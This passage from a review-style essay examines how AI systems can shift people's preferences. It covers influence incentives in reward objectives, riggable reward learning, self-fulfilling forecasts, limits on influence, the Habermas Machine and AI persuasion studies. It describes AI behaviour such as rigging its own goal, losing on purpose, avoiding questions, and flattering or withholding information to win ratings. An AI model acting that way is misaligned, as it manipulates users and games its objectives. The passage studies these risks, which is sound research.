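| Constrained real-time reward | Current scores, as long as his wants develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Forbids helpful influence too |
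| Myopic reward | His current score for the next step only | Keeps him as he is now | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one set of wants the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Designers must know which wants are right |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction for every possible self | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

A system that ignores the future can still have an incentive to influence people. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even if this leaves users disillusioned with everything it recommends afterwards. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. Longer planning makes clickbait less attractive, but it can also make spending time on changing someone's tastes worthwhile, as it does with Bob. A system may also plan further ahead than its designers think. If it picks each video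 to lengthen the whole viewing session, and its designers keep retraining it on the results, it can learn much the same long-term strategy as a system built to plan ahead.

A fixed target can also reward influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. He then comes to hate being a poet and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original scores. The AI changed his wants as a side effect of satisfying them. Carroll's group also counts this as an influence incentive. By their definition, one exists whenever every best policy makes a person's wants develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing.

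ParetoUD, short for "Pareto" and "unambiguously desirable", is the group's own proposal. It lets the AI influence someone only if none of her possible selves would be worse off than if the AI had done nothing. It also excludes any policy if another permitted policy would make one self better off and none worse off. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the AI may encourage one of the careers. If the AI moves Mara's weight in either direction, however, some possible Mara will probably object, and the AI will have to leave her alone. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always meets the first condition, so the objective would often recommend it.

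### The same numbers with a different story

The numbers in Bob's case also fit Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the nudges even on days when she was tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana but the AI in Bob's case should leave him alone.

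If that is right, no rule based only on the actions, the scores and how one state leads to another can get both cases right. Carroll's group draw this conclusion with the caveat that the description may have left out something that matters. One could add that Diana joined a gym last month, or that the conspiracy theories are false. This seems a good reply in principle, but deciding which facts to add requires a view about what makes influence acceptable. The origin test and Ammann's standard also depend on these missing facts, such as how the change came about and whether the person could have stopped it.

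### Idealized wants as the target

Of the eight objectives, only privileged reward can use idealized wants directly, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* lists coherent extrapolated volition as an example. If designers knew that Mara's reflective endpoint was 0.6, they could have the AI score everything by what Mara would want at 0.6.

Carroll's group doubt that designers could find this out. Designers would have to either infer it from Mara's biased answers, which would require a correct theory of her biases, or put her in a condition where her answers were unbiased. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient and perceive everything vividly, and nobody can put Mara in that condition. The model therefore includes only states that a person could reach. One could add an ideal Mara to the selves that ParetoUD protects,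 but she would get only a veto, and the Mara whom the assistant had flattered would get the same veto.

An AI that knew the endpoint could still lead Mara away from it, just as serving Derek's ambition made him hate poetry. If the ideal Mara would give great weight to the children a clinic saves, the AI might persuade the actual Mara to take a job there, even if the work would exhaust her and leave her at 0.3. By the ideal Mara's scores, the children could easily outweigh the change in the actual Mara. An endpoint is safer as a benchmark for judging influence than as a target for an AI to maximize, but this difference disappears if developers train the AI to score well on the benchmark.

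### Learning a target without steering it

An AI would have to learn Mara's endpoint before using it for either purpose. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn what to aim for while already acting. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer as final. A banker's career would bring the child 10 points and a doctor's 1, so banking is the easier goal.

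If the child knows that her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can pick her goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every point, the learner's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. The child's process would be unriggable if each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because asking either parent would then give her an even chance of each goal.

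She could still affect her goal, though. If her parents happened to disagree, the one she asked would decide it. An uninfluenceable process rules this out by making the goal depend on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. In symbols, there must be some fixed probability of each reward function R in each possible world, such that after any history of actions and observations

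P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The learner's actions can change what it knows about which world it is in, but not which R goes with that world. In the child's case, this holds if her parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then only reveals what both already think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that changes its goal to having its opponent win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. The AI will still press the button, because it can then achieve its goal easily by losing on purpose.

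A riggable learner may also avoid questions. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the banker's money without asking and expected 4.9 points. By the correct standard, it scored −0.1. An assistant that scored better when Mara wanted an easy life might likewise never ask her about the clinic.

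Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that person would have written if nobody had ever turned the AI on. For Mara, the corresponding target is the endpoint she would have reached if nobody had switched the assistant on. This approach also avoids Yudkowsky's order-of-evaluation problem, because the AI's actions no longer affect the future it has to predict.

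The drawback is that people can't easily correct the target later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone. If they misdescribed Mara's reflection, the AI would keep pursuing the wrong target.

### Four ways to move Mara's endpoint

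An AI that tried to compute Mara's reflective endpoint could influence that endpoint when it asks what she wants, when it chooses what a simulated Mara sees, when it tells the real Mara the result, and when it is rewarded for her later agreement. Armstrong and colleagues' definitions apply differently to these four cases.

Asking a question is a kind of influence, because its wording can change the answer, as it did with the philosophers' rescue plans. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that preferences also vary depending on whether people choose, rate or price the options. An AI that picks the questions can therefore steer the answers. If researchers wrote the questionnaire and gave it to Mara before she first used the assistant, the AI couldn't influence her in this way. The researchers' wording might still influence her, but the definitions only concern what the AI can do.

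The AI could choose what a simulated Mara reads and in what order. In the invented example of the two texts, the order alone decided whether she ended at 0.63 or 0.37. If the AI picks the order, the process is riggable. If designers fix the order in advance, or describe the whole setting in advance as Christiano did, the endpoint becomes a fact for the AI to discover. But an uninfluenceable process can still be bad. For example, the charity could fix a one-sided reading list in advance, and the AI could not change the result.

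Rewarding the AI for Mara's later agreement uses the final-reward objective again. Carroll's group see something similar in the common practice of training chat assistants on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery and withholding information if they make an answer look better. The process is riggable because the AI can influence the person who will do the rating. Both definitions exclude such a reward, and the envelope method would replace it with a prediction of what Mara would have approved of if the AI had never influenced her.

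Neither definition fully accounts for the effect of telling Mara the prediction. The AI could use a process it cannot influence to predict correctly where she would end up if nobody told her the prediction. Telling her the result may still change where she actually ends up.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose Mara trusts the AI so much that if it tells her her endpoint is e, she settles at 3e² − 2e³. This made-up rule exaggerates what she hears. If the AI says 0.6, she decides she must be a generous person and settles at about 0.65. If it says 0.4, she settles at about 0.35.

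Most forecasts would then be wrong, but an AI that knows how she reacts can look for one that comes true. It needs an e for which 3e² − 2e³ = e, and the solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1. If it announces 0, Mara gives up on strangers altogether, and if it announces 1, she devotes herself to them. Either way the forecast is accurate. The forecast also determines how the assistant is judged, because its influence would count as an improvement if the endpoint were 0 and as a distortion if it were 0.5 or 1.

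The three forecasts differ in how they respond to small errors. Suppose the AI announces 0.51, sees where Mara settles, announces that number, and repeats this. She will drift up towards 1, or down towards 0 if the AI starts at 0.49. Announcements near 0 or 1 move her closer to that end, so 0 and 1 are stable and 0.5 is not. If Mara took an announcement of 0.5 to mean 0.52, she would settle at about 0.53, but if she took 0 to mean 0.02, she would settle at about 0.001. When she is likely to mishear slightly, the extreme forecasts are therefore safer for an AI rewarded for accuracy, even though nobody meant to reward it for making her an extremist.

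Social scientists noticed long ago that public forecasts could confirm themselves. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, addressed the opposite worry, that a public forecast might always defeat itself. They showed that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions and still publish a correct prediction. Simon's example was an election in which the published forecast affects how people vote. As long as the result varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same bounds, at least one forecast will come true if published. In Mara's case, the worry is that too many forecasts would come true.

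More recent work on performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, studies the same effect in machine learning, where using a model can change the data it has to predict. A model can be the best fit for the data its own use produces, even though another model would predict more accurately if it were used instead. A good fit to data collected after a model is in use is therefore weak evidence that the model found something that was there before.

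The problem depends on how strongly Mara reacts to a forecast. Suppose she would reach 0.6 if she heard no forecast, and that hearing one would move her 30% of the way from 0.6 towards the number announced. Then only a forecast of 0.6 would come true, so an accurate forecaster would not change where she ends up. A dishonest one could still move her to 0.72 by announcing 1. Researchers could test which rule is closer to the truth by telling similar people different numbers and seeing where they settle, though they would have to deceive some of them.

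The AI could also report its forecast to a regulator instead of to Mara. Then hearing the forecast couldn't change her, and the regulator could use it to judge the assistant. But Mara would lose the chance to object to the forecast, and her objection might be the best evidence that the AI had misunderstood her.

### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems will influence people whatever designers do, and in 2026 they proposed rules to govern that influence. Under their proposal, a system estimates what would make a person's life go well over time and tries to bring it about within constraints. These include the limit on influence, the endorsement requirement and the rule against adding to the person's factual errors. The system also must not set the person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments, and it should keep their options open when it is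 unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what the AI does from how designers present it, since a screen layout can influence Mara even if the assistant's replies are fair.

Bob's AI would exceed Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence immediately, because a converted Bob is far from the Bob who would have existed without it. In Mara's case, the result depends on how quickly her weight falls and how the limit is set. Suppose her weight would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant, and each of ten conversations lowers it by 0.01. Her distance from 0.5 is 0.01 after the first conversation and 0.1 after the last, and the ten distances add up to 0.55. If the assistant had lowered her weight to 0.4 in the first conversation and kept it there, the distances would add up to 1. A total budget of 0.6 would therefore allow the slow decline and forbid the sudden one. Kanwal and Tran also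 describe their cap at each step as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline, so a cap of 0.1 would allow both declines.

The total also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts. If Mara learns something from the assistant that permanently changes how she gives, that change will use more of the budget than a fad she drops after a week. This seems backwards for education, unless the baseline is a tutor who would have taught her the same thing.

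Kanwal and Tran's measure can also miss an influence, because it compares only a person's average expected preferences. If an assistant were equally likely to push Mara's weight to 0.1 or 0.9, her expected weight would still be 0.5 and the measured influence would be zero. Unriggability has the same weakness because it also constrains only an average. Carroll's group avoid this by comparing the probabilities of all the ways a person's wants might develop, and Kanwal and Tran could do the same.

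The limit covers three of the four channels, since asking Mara questions, telling her a forecast and working for her approval all change the real Mara. It does not cover the fourth, which is what the AI shows a simulated Mara. An AI could move her computed endpoint from 0.63 to 0.37 by swapping two texts, without changing the real Mara's wants. The requirement that she endorse the outcome doesn't prevent this either. A developer adopting the proposal would have to add a procedure for finding the endpoint that the AI cannot influence, and someone would have to choose that procedure.

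Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits, and they describe these choices as partly normative. The system would also need to predict how her wants would have developed without it. They say researchers will have to learn how wants change from data. Their paper is a formal sketch and reports no experiments.

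## The Habermas Machine and other trials of AI-assisted reflection

Some researchers have gone beyond formal models and measured what happens to people's views when AI systems take part in their reflection. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built one such system, the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes statements for a divided group to agree on. They tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

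### How the machine finds common ground

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately spends five minutes writing an opinion. A language model then drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It repeats this process to produce several winners, which the participants rank. They privately criticize their top choice, the system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and they rank again. Finally, they choose between the best early statement and the best revised one.

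To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus each time their group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

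In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the early one between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it only because it came later and they had worked for it, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote criticisms, but the machine received the criticisms for only some of the revised statements, and participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

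The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the increase. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged in a similar way, which suggests that a good compromise can have this effect whoever writes it.

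### Whether the machine steered them

A mediator could produce agreement by favouring one side, so Tessler and colleagues scored how far each text leaned for or against the proposal. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the early statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority.

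The most relevant test is a citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, who met online in groups for three weekly sessions. Every group considered the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate discussions led to similar views. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

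This looks like the convergence Habermas hoped for, but every group had the same mediator. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements in favour of a proposal moved further towards it. They found no clear relationship and concluded that bias in the AI doesn't explain the shifts. Their check can detect a bias that varied between groups, but it could easily miss one that affected all the groups alike. It also measures only whether a statement is for or against a proposal, and the machine might change minds through the considerations it chose to mention. If it always mentioned the cost of prisons and seldom the victims of crime, separate groups might converge because they had read similar statements.

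### Endorsement and free discussion

The experiments measured how many people endorsed a statement and how many ended on the same side, but Habermas's conditions concern how people reach agreement. The machine meets some of these conditions well. Everyone has the same time and space to write, and every predicted ranking counts equally. Shy people can contribute without interrupting anyone, and participants don't have to speak in front of their boss.

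But participants never speak to each other. They can criticize the group statement, but they can't ask the person behind an opinion to justify it. The machine doesn't check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. People abroad who would be affected by a new asylum policy had no part in discussing it. Tessler and colleagues also note that someone may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that remains, so endorsement doesn't always mean agreement on the issue. Participants said their own view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of the rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

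*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he treated agreement as something speakers presuppose rather than as their goal. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already expresses a view about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also worry that such tools take the politics out of political questions. A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* adds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

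Volpe's point matters for influence as well as democracy. The model that predicts rankings was trained on earlier participants' rankings, so a statement that persuaded people through its wording would have counted as a success, just like one that captured what they already thought. This gives the system a mild version of the influence incentive that Carroll's group described.

One concern in the follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* is that if the model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will represent them less well. The essay suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. It also considers adding an AI coach to help each person work out their opinion beforehand, but warns that the rapport this builds could make manipulation easier. Such a coach would be much closer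 to Mara's assistant than the machine is.

### Asking people which values are wiser

The Habermas Machine starts from the opinions people bring to it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to look beneath opinions to people's values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they developed moral graph elicitation, which collects values from many people and records which ones they consider wiser. They wanted to give AI developers a target for training.

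They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The third is a question about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the person about what a chatbot should consider in its reply.

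If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 would ask about choices they had made, or about someone they admired, until it could describe what they paid attention to when choosing. It wrote this up as a "values card" that the person could edit. One card might list ways to help the girl make her own decision, and another might list older people who could advise her. Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else.

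People then read stories written by GPT-4 in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. They judged whether this person had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". The researchers defined a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. When a majority answered "yes", the move became an arrow in the "moral graph". The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

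PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, then picked out the wisest values. If some people think that value A improves on B, and others think that D improves on A, then D also gains from the support for A. In the abortion case, this raised the ranking of a value that came from a woman with relevant experience, while counting direct votes would have lowered it slightly.

About 97% of participants ended up with a values card, and 89% felt the process represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't voted for their value. People who started with more ideological answers were just as likely to say their values expressed what they cared about.

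### How far the interviewer could steer

GPT-4 chose the questions, judged when an answer was specific enough and worded the card. Suppose it interviewed Mara about how a chatbot should advise someone deciding how much to give away. If she said "charity begins at home", it might ask about a time she had looked after herself or a time she had helped a neighbour. She could approve the card that came from either question as an honest account of her values, but the two cards would support different advice. Her approval therefore shows that she recognizes the value, but another interviewer might have found a different one.

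The stories are more open to steering. GPT-4 grouped values that might improve on one another, worked out what one value could clarify about another, and wrote the story so that moving from one to the other would look like a gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may have been judging the values, or only following a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model can affect their method. One could test for this by having GPT-4 write each story in both directions and showing each version to half of the participants. If most people in one half thought Mara grew wiser when she moved from duty to self-care, and most in the other half thought she grew wiser when she moved from self-care to duty, the arrow between those values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

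The definition of wisdom is also less reliable when a change in values itself leads a person to endorse the change. Someone who joins a cult may sincerely report that she no longer needs her old values because the new ones have clarified what mattered. The procedure partly guards against this by asking for the judgment of people who haven't been through the change, though they rely on GPT-4's account of it.

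Following a chain of arrows has the same problem as Christiano's small steps, because people may approve of every step but not of where the steps lead. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that judgments of wisdom carry over from one step to the next. They report that this seems to hold for at least one step, and that longer chains need more research.

### Predicting what someone would think

Both systems need people to take part, which limits how much reflection they can support. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants using AI mediators still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and it proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. An AI representative would then reflect on Mara's behalf, and the result would be worth having only if the representative changed its position when she would have changed hers.

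*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tests a simple version of this ability. The researchers asked 391 people for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs. Each person read three messages from other participants and then gave their view again. For each person, a language model received a profile with that person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality traits. It then read the same three messages and had to answer as that person would, which the models struggled to do.

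Even good results would need careful interpretation, because the messages changed people's views only a little on the whole and moved them slightly towards balanced positions. A program that always predicted "no change" might therefore seem quite accurate without modelling how anyone responds to arguments. A useful simulation has to predict more accurately than that program for the people who did change their minds.

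The Habermas Machine's predictions are more encouraging. Its small prediction model did better than a much larger and newer model that had only received instructions, and the follow-up essay attributes this mainly to training on people's actual rankings. Developers can collect such rankings by asking people which statement they prefer today, but nobody can collect examples of what people concluded after ideal reflection, so there is nothing similar to train on or to check the predictions against.

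### How easily conversation moves people

An assistant that helps people reflect can also persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how well AI persuades. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

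Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems did 4.6 points better than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly help. Their disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as they did.

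Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This weakens the evidence from satisfaction surveys, including those in which users of the Habermas Machine seldom reported unwanted pressure and most participants in the moral graph felt well represented. People can report only the influence they notice, and they may take a misleading selection of facts for information.

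The fourth experiment is close to Mara's case. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI had instructions to describe what donations achieve. We can't tell from the 21 pence whether the AI helped people see what they already cared about or talked them into something, and the same system could presumably have argued for keeping the money.

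Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on giving had also disappeared when people received a new £1. These results are reassuring about single conversations, but Mara talked to her assistant for six months, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The results also suggest that a view recorded straight after a conversation is a poor stand-in for a reflective endpoint. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement immediately after the discussions, and some of the eight points might have disappeared by the following spring.

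These persuaders were trying to persuade, so the results show what AI can do, not what an ordinary assistant tends to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of real conversations, examines how assistants behave in ordinary use. Its reviewers look for "reality distortion" and "value judgment distortion", among other things, and use a different benchmark for each. They judge beliefs against the facts, and flag a conversation if the AI invents statistics, endorses unfounded beliefs or lets a serious error pass. They also flag a conversation if the user accepts what the AI says without question.

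For values, reviewers flag an AI that gives confident moral judgments "rather than helping user clarify own values", or that tells the user what to prioritize. The criteria don't describe what the user would want after reflection. They set a standard for the AI's conduct, which is closer to Ammann's concern with how values change than to a measure of distance from an endpoint. An advantage of this standard is that someone can apply it by reading the conversation.

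The standard might flag Mara's assistant if it told her to put herself first, but miss it if it only described failed aid programmes, because its reports could all be accurate and contain no moral judgment. The standard may also flag good advice. If Mara were planning to cheat a friend and an assistant plainly told her not to, that would be a confident moral judgment, but few people would say it had distorted her values. User ratings wouldn't settle such cases, since people may be delighted with an assistant that has flattered them.

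### An experiment on where reflection ends

None of these studies can show that people reached the views they would have reached without help, or with different help. To show that, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to different assistants and different orders of argument, then compare their final views.

Suppose several hundred people who give strangers a weight of 0.5, like the earlier Mara, discuss the case for helping and the case for their own projects. Half use assistant A and half use assistant B. Half of each group starts with the case for helping. Six months later, their average weights might be as follows.

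| | Helping first | Projects first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Assistant B | 0.52 | 0.40 |

In this invented result, changing the order moves the average by 0.12 and changing the assistant moves it by 0.06. Three of the four averages are above the halfway point of 0.45, and one is below. If all four had been between 0.5 and 0.58, we would have much better grounds for judging against her assistant.

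If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, the experiment would need about 180 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 at the 5% significance level. Hackenburg and colleagues had many times that number. Keeping people involved for six months would be harder and more expensive than recruiting them.

Averages could hide large shifts in opposite directions, as they can in Kanwal and Tran's measure, so the researchers would need to report the whole spread within each group. Some of that spread would come from differences between the people. Since each person can reflect for the first time only once, we would never see where Mara would have ended up with the other assistant. The random assignment would only show how much the assistants and the orders matter for people like her.

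A narrow spread might also arise because assistants trained on much the same text share a bias. To check for this, some participants should work with a human tutor or read the same arguments without help. A narrow spread, like any agreement between endpoints, wouldn't rule out a distortion that every participant started with.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to human or AI persuaders and followed up months later, but each persuader argued for a set position, so the results show how far people could be pushed in one direction. Tessler and colleagues compared people with and without a mediator, but used only one kind of AI mediator. The experiments with the boxcar cases varied the order of the cases, but the participants were philosophers who reflected for only a minute or two.

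*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it varies how much of a group is artificial. Groups worked together on descriptions, with AI agents making up between none and 75% of the members. The final descriptions' similarity in meaning was 8% higher in groups with 12.5% agents than in groups of humans alone. Groups with many agents reached about as much agreement as groups with few, but in a different way. A few agents adapted to the humans and helped them settle on something within the range of their own descriptions, whereas many agents led the humans to a consensus. Measuring only agreement would not have revealed this difference. However, the players were choosing words for a game and had no reason to care as much about the result as Mara does about how she lives.
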